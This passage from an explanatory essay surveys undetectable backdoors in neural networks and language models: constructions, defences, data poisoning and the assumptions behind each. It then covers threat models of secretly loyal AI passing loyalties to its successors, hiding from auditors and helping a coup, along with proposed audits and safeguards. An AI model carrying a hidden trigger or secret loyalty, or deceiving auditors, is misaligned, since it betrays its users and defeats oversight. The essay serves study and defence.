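Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) have come closest, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a scrambled version of any other program with the same size and behaviour. In their model, an honest company trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest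 company does the same but inserts a backdoor just before obfuscating. If one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist, the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

This answers the open question only for companies that also obfuscate their models without backdoors. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might do so to protect trade secrets and private training data. But if other suppliers deliver ordinary weights, an obfuscated network stands out whether or not it has a backdoor. The method is also currently far too inefficient for practical use.

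Two papers from 2026 instead extend white-box undetectability to deeper networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint signal to some of the weights in the final layers of an already trained image classifier, then cover the signal with random noise. Finding the signal is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly increased variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same problem to backdoor a second kind of shallow network.

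On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The proof compares the rigged model with a copy of the original with similar noise added, not with the original itself. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a buyer who knew the original's score might notice the larger losses. The attacker adds the same fixed pattern to every image, so comparing an image with and without the trigger reveals the pattern.

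Bogdanov and colleagues achieve a stronger kind of concealment. Their networks can be deep, but the first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers must neither magnify small differences nor shrink large ones too much. The trainer picks a secret vector z, with each entry either +1 or −1, and draws the rows of the matrix so that the product of each row with z is almost zero. The inputs x and x + z then produce almost the same output. This is the reverse of Snoogle's trick, because the attacker makes a change that should affect the output but barely does.

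An honestly generated random matrix almost certainly has such vectors too, but nobody can find them efficiently. Planting one therefore hardly changes the distribution of matrices. Even a tester with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. As with Dual EC's d, inspection cannot show whether anyone knows the secret. But here too, anyone who sees a single pair of inputs can subtract them to recover z, so the backdoor can be replicated.

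These proofs apply less directly to language models. A sentence has no low-order digits in which to hide a signature, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which conceals data inside ordinary-looking text. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes another construction, which builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. No efficient attacker can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with access to the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. None of these results covers a language model that a company trains and releases in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorems cover two types of network with a single hidden layer, so their warning that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" is broader than those theorems.

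### Defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor

The signature check usually survives if a client trains the model a little further. It never fires on ordinary data, so gradient descent, which adjusts weights according to their effect on the output, leaves it unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can modify any network so that further training has no effect, by running three copies side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, which cannot change the vote, so every gradient is zero. A client who tried to fine-tune this network would become suspicious when nothing changed. Whether the Random Fourier Features backdoor can survive further training is an open question. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some configurations but not reliably.

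The client could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. This does not stop the Random Fourier Features attack, because the trainer runs the agreed algorithm and tampers only with its randomness. The client must also secure the randomness, either by supplying it, by requiring proof that the trainer sampled it correctly, or by having several servers generate it jointly. Publishing the seed behind Dual EC's Q would have served the same purpose. Producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training. They also help only a client who is buying computing power and can specify the algorithm, which a client paying for expertise usually cannot do.

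Adding noise to inputs requires no cooperation from the trainer. The client evaluates the model at many random points around the input and averages the answers, so nearby inputs receive similar results whatever the model contains. This smoothing blocks triggers that are much smaller than the radius of the noise. A larger radius blocks more triggers but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the radius can design a bigger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), a group that includes two of the 2022 authors, take a harsher view in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They write that smoothing "is not an effective defense against malicious backdoors", because an attacker can corrupt all the answers around a chosen input.

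Their alternative never shows the model the suspicious input. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly modulo n, except on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The user repeats this several times with new values of u and takes the most common answer. The same idea can remove backdoors from a model without detecting them if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern, such as a roughly linear or polynomial one. This requirement is a severe restriction for a loan classifier and an even more severe one for a language model.

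Another option is to catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that differs from f at x* but almost nowhere else.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

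The random trigger is essential. An attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases look the same.

A defender with unlimited computing power can tell whether a given input triggers the backdoor, provided the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs. The defender learns a new function from samples of the suspect one and compares the two functions' outputs on the given input. Because the backdoored function almost always agrees with the original, the new function will probably lack the backdoor, and a majority vote over many such functions makes the result reliable. How small the share must be depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way.

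Even when limited to realistic computing power, the defence works for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It fails for logic circuits in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Decision trees are especially easy to defend because the defender only has to check whether the input ends up on an unusually deep branch.

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They note that the analogy is flawed because nothing in ordinary training corresponds to an attacker who must accept a random trigger. Defences based on relearning are also less reassuring against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process produced the deception. On the other hand, the developer of such a system has the whole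 training record, and in their impossibility proof, a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger.

### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on unproven assumptions, since nobody has proved that even one-way functions exist. The constructions also rely on different assumptions to conceal a backdoor than to keep others from using it.

| Construction | Concealment depends on | Exclusive use depends on |
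|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | one-way functions, against queries only | one-way functions |
| Random Fourier Features (2022) | lattice problems | not established |
| Obfuscated networks (2024) | one-way functions and obfuscation | one-way functions and obfuscation |
| Signal in trained weights (2026) | Sparse PCA | not established |
| Random first layer (2026) | no unproved assumption | lattice problems, until one pair of inputs leaks |

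If someone found a fast method for lattice problems, a client could use it to test an old Random Fourier Features model for a backdoor. The method would also let anyone find colliding inputs in networks with a random first layer, whether honest or rigged, but they still could not tell which networks were rigged.

Lattice problems also underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that cryptographers extensively scrutinised the assumption that these problems are hard while preparing the post-quantum standards, and that breaking it would disrupt computing far beyond machine learning.

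## Whether the precedent extends to AI with secret loyalties (2025–2026)

The machine-learning backdoors described so far make a model misbehave on inputs that the attacker has altered. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes the broader danger of AI systems that secretly work for one person and eventually help that person seize a country.

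### From a company's research department to a coup

Even dictators rely on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to follow orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI able to replace these people would remove that check on power. The replacements might be openly loyal to a head of state or a general, but they might also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The secret version assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and goes roughly as follows:

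1. A company automates its AI research, so few people see how it builds new models.
2. The chief executive tells the AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation designs its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The armed forces test and deploy systems that these models designed, without finding the loyalty.
5. The executive orders the systems to carry out a coup.

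Davidson and colleagues expect the second step to be the hardest, because other models might detect the attempt and oppose it. Once loyal systems do the research, they can help with every later step. Military inspectors might therefore arrive several AI generations too late, and the AI they use to inspect the new systems might share the loyalty. The plotter would not need to control every weapon, because coups by small forces can succeed if the rest of the military does not intervene. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967.

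In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but they expected automated research to make it much easier. In *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* (2025), Dave Banerjee, who writes about protecting AI systems from tampering, argued that attackers would gain nothing valuable by making a model like Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus loyal to them. He expected them to wait for AI that could stage a coup or make its successors loyal.

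### What the coup argument takes from cryptography

The coup report has a footnote citing Goldwasser and colleagues' paper on undetectable backdoors and Christiano and colleagues' paper on defending against backdoors as research on whether "trojans" are possible and how to detect them. A trojan, in this sense, controls a model's behaviour on a few rare inputs. Davidson and colleagues use the footnote to distinguish trojans from secret loyalties, by which they mean AI systems "reliably and flexibly optimising for the interest of their true controllers".

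So the coup argument does not rest on the proofs of undetectability. The distinction is unclear only in a fictional scenario, where the head of a government AI project makes all new systems loyal to himself and the narrator calls this loyalty a "backdoor".

The report mentions neither kleptography nor Dual EC. Its only link to them is through Goldwasser and colleagues, who credit Young and Yung. Two later essays on secret loyalties, Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, don't mention kleptography or Dual EC either. The second does list cryptographic backdoors among the things an attacker with access to a model's weights might insert.

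Kleptography bears more directly on a possibility that Davidson and colleagues raise in another footnote. If military inspectors examine weapons closely but pay less attention to the AI that designs them, secretly loyal AI designers might hide vulnerabilities in the weapons instead of loyalties. Foreign hackers could also exploit an ordinary vulnerability, but only the plotter could exploit one built like Young and Yung's backdoors, even after someone else found it.

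### Broad and narrow loyalties

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They have in mind loyalties that someone instils on purpose, and they classify them along two dimensions:

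- **Breadth of activation** is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects behaviour. A narrow loyalty might respond only to a password, while a broad one looks for opportunities in every conversation.
- **Breadth of action** is how much the model decides for itself. At the narrow end it carries out one act that the attacker specified in advance, and at the broad end it chooses whatever would help the principal most.

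A loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions is an ordinary backdoor. The coup scenario requires a loyalty that is broad at least in the actions it can produce, because nobody can specify in advance how to pass a loyalty on to models that do not exist yet.

Kwon and colleagues also point to Grok 4, a publicly used model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because nobody had instilled it. The behaviour also appeared in ordinary use, without anyone needing a key.

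Other models may favour particular people without anyone intending it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports tests in which eight leading models worked inside an organisation under a human supervisor. Their recommendations tended to favour the supervisor's personal interests, although nobody had told them to. An auditor who finds favouritism therefore still has to determine whether someone introduced it deliberately.

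### Waiting for a key or for an opportunity

An auditor would have to forge a digital signature to trigger the signature-check backdoor. A broad loyalty takes effect when the principal stands to gain, and an auditor can stage that situation without a signature. For instance, the auditor can ask the model to compare bids for a contract when one bidder belongs to the suspected principal, then change the owner's name and see whether the recommendation changes.

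| | Backdoor with a cryptographic key | Broad secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | an input that only the key holder can make | a chance to help the principal |
| What the model then does | what the attacker specified | what the model judges useful |
| What an auditor needs in order to trigger it | the key | a convincing situation |
| What keeps it hidden | a hard mathematical problem | the model's skill and the auditor's limits |

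No theorem guarantees that the staged situation will reveal a secret loyalty, or that the loyalty will stay hidden. Banerjee expects a loyal AI to behave well for a long time and act only once it has enough influence, so an auditor may have to simulate much higher stakes than a contract. A lattice problem that is infeasible today stays infeasible until someone finds a better algorithm or builds a much more powerful computer, but an auditor's chance of detecting a concealed loyalty could change with every new model, whether it is the one being audited or one the auditor uses.

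Exclusive use carries over only in part. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a loyal AI may need to communicate with its principal, because the principal's wishes can change, and must then be able to tell the principal from everyone else. Auditors can therefore impersonate the principal and watch what the AI does, though this would fail if the AI required a valid signature.

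Loyalties with narrow triggers are closer to the cryptographic case. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that narrow loyalties in small open models were hard to detect through queries alone, but that monitoring the training data could reveal them.

### What poisoned training data cannot hide

An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data to change its behaviour. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that this method cannot give the attacker the advantage that a digital signature gives its owner.

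Let V be the secret rule that identifies triggers, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, V can influence training only through the labels on a set of examples. If the attack works, the model misbehaves when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally otherwise, so anyone can determine V(x) from the model's behaviour on x. Training has therefore turned labelled examples into a program that computes V, as a learning algorithm does.

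A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and obtain a copy of the trigger rule V. If the attacker's method misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs, the copy's error rate is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. Poisoning can install only rules that efficient algorithms can learn, so the defender can reconstruct any rule installed this way. Hiding a key in the weights does not help the attacker if the key can get there only through the labels.

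Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. Under the other, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024, and the sequence was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the four models gave these results, where guessing would score 50%:

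| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| one position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| 16 weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules had a secret key, but the attacker's models could learn only the first. Under the second, they memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

The theorem assumes that the defender can read all the weights and inputs, knows the training procedure apart from V, and has representative labelled examples, including triggers. The model must also compute V without consulting an outside server. Obtaining the examples is the hard part. Kaneko suggests that they could come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident, but acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers rare. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of secret strings that all had to appear together. By probing the model, an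 existing search method found enough examples with up to eight strings, but most runs with ten strings failed.

The result does not cover direct editing of the weights, tampering with the randomness used in training, or choosing training inputs to suit a secret key. It is therefore compatible with both of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, since the signature check alters the network directly and the Random Fourier Features attack tampers with the random numbers. Reconstructing a trigger rule is also a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

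Against secret loyalties, the theorem is most useful when the attacker can tamper only with data. Davidson and colleagues worry most about company leaders, who may also control the code and the weights. A broad loyalty may have no fixed rule V to reconstruct, because the model judges each situation as it arises.

### Whether auditors could find a loyalty

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which an AI acquires unintended harmful goals, because every loyalty has a principal and few principals are plausible. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, including heads of AI companies and senior officials in the United States and rival countries, or between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones counting all technical insiders. An auditor can check 2,000 names, but not every possible value of a 256-bit key or every goal a misaligned AI might have.

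Testing each name takes more work than testing a key, however, because a key either works or fails, while a loyalty appears as a pattern of favouritism across many realistic cases. The auditor also has to distinguish deliberate favouritism from the unplanned kind that *Loyalty Capture* describes.

Banerjee also proposes having laboratories check one another. A single principal is unlikely to infiltrate all of them, so a government could give the same task to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and investigate any discrepancies. Such comparisons would be less useful against misalignment, which might affect every company's models at once. Cross-checking also fails if one company pulls far ahead, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

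Davidson and colleagues had raised the same difficulty a year earlier. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated. An outside auditor whose models were four months behind might then be using AI that was effectively years out of date.

Companies may also refuse to show auditors a model's internals or training data, citing safety, national security or trade secrecy. Davidson and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which a team that could only query a model did not find its hidden objective, while teams that also had the training data did.

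Banerjee also proposes rerunning an attacker's method and studying the traces it leaves, although he calls this a weak claim. Kaneko's proof supports a version of it for poisoned labels. The Random Fourier Features backdoor is a counterexample, because knowing the method does not help a tester find the backdoor.

Banerjee also expects attackers to need help from AI systems that do research, and to have to ask for it in more or less plain language. Companies could therefore monitor the instructions people give these systems. Monitoring would work better against a junior engineer than against a chief executive. Davidson and colleagues warn that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or reduced legal liability.

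Discovery could also deter attackers, since companies can fire them and governments can prosecute them. Catching one misaligned model, by contrast, does not stop the next training run from producing another. But *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that accidental loyalties might be common. If they are, an employee who planted a loyalty could claim it was accidental, and investigators would struggle to prove intent, as critics of Dual EC did.

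These positions are compatible because a loyalty may be easier to find than misalignment and still escape an auditor with weaker AI and limited access. Banerjee's argument is strongest while several laboratories have similar capabilities and let outsiders inspect their work. In the coup scenario, at least one of those conditions has failed. Banerjee and Davidson both co-wrote a research agenda on secret loyalties that Kwon posted in May 2026.

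### Protecting the training process and dividing control

To make loyalties harder to insert, Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing model development among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and restricting access to the weights, with rules that also bind senior executives. They also recommend that a company compute a digital fingerprint of each model right after training, store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, and regularly check that the model still matches it. This check could reveal a later substitution, like the one an intruder made to Juniper's constant, but not a loyalty already present when the company took the fingerprint.

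Independent auditors would therefore need the training data, the code with its history of changes, and logs of how people and AI systems built the model. Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to have access to AI research capabilities as strong as the company's own. A separate team should try to insert loyalties under realistic conditions, to test whether the safeguards as a whole would stop or catch a real attempt.

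For military systems, Davidson and colleagues propose using several suppliers, so that no single one could provide enough compromised weapons for a coup. But suppliers that all design their products with the same company's AI could pass on the same loyalty. Dual EC spread in a similar way, through products from different companies that relied on the same two points. The designs should therefore draw on AI from several independent developers, and the weapons should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI. Davidson and colleagues also advise against merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks make it necessary, because that could leave nobody outside the project with the expertise to check its models.

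Many of these measures would slow research down, and a leader intent on seizing power could try to remove them. Davidson and colleagues expect outside oversight and contracts with governments to be harder for one person to cancel than a company's internal rules. They want the safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. NIST withdrew Dual EC nine years after the first warning to the standards committee. In a similar period, an automated laboratory could pass a secret loyalty through many generations of models.
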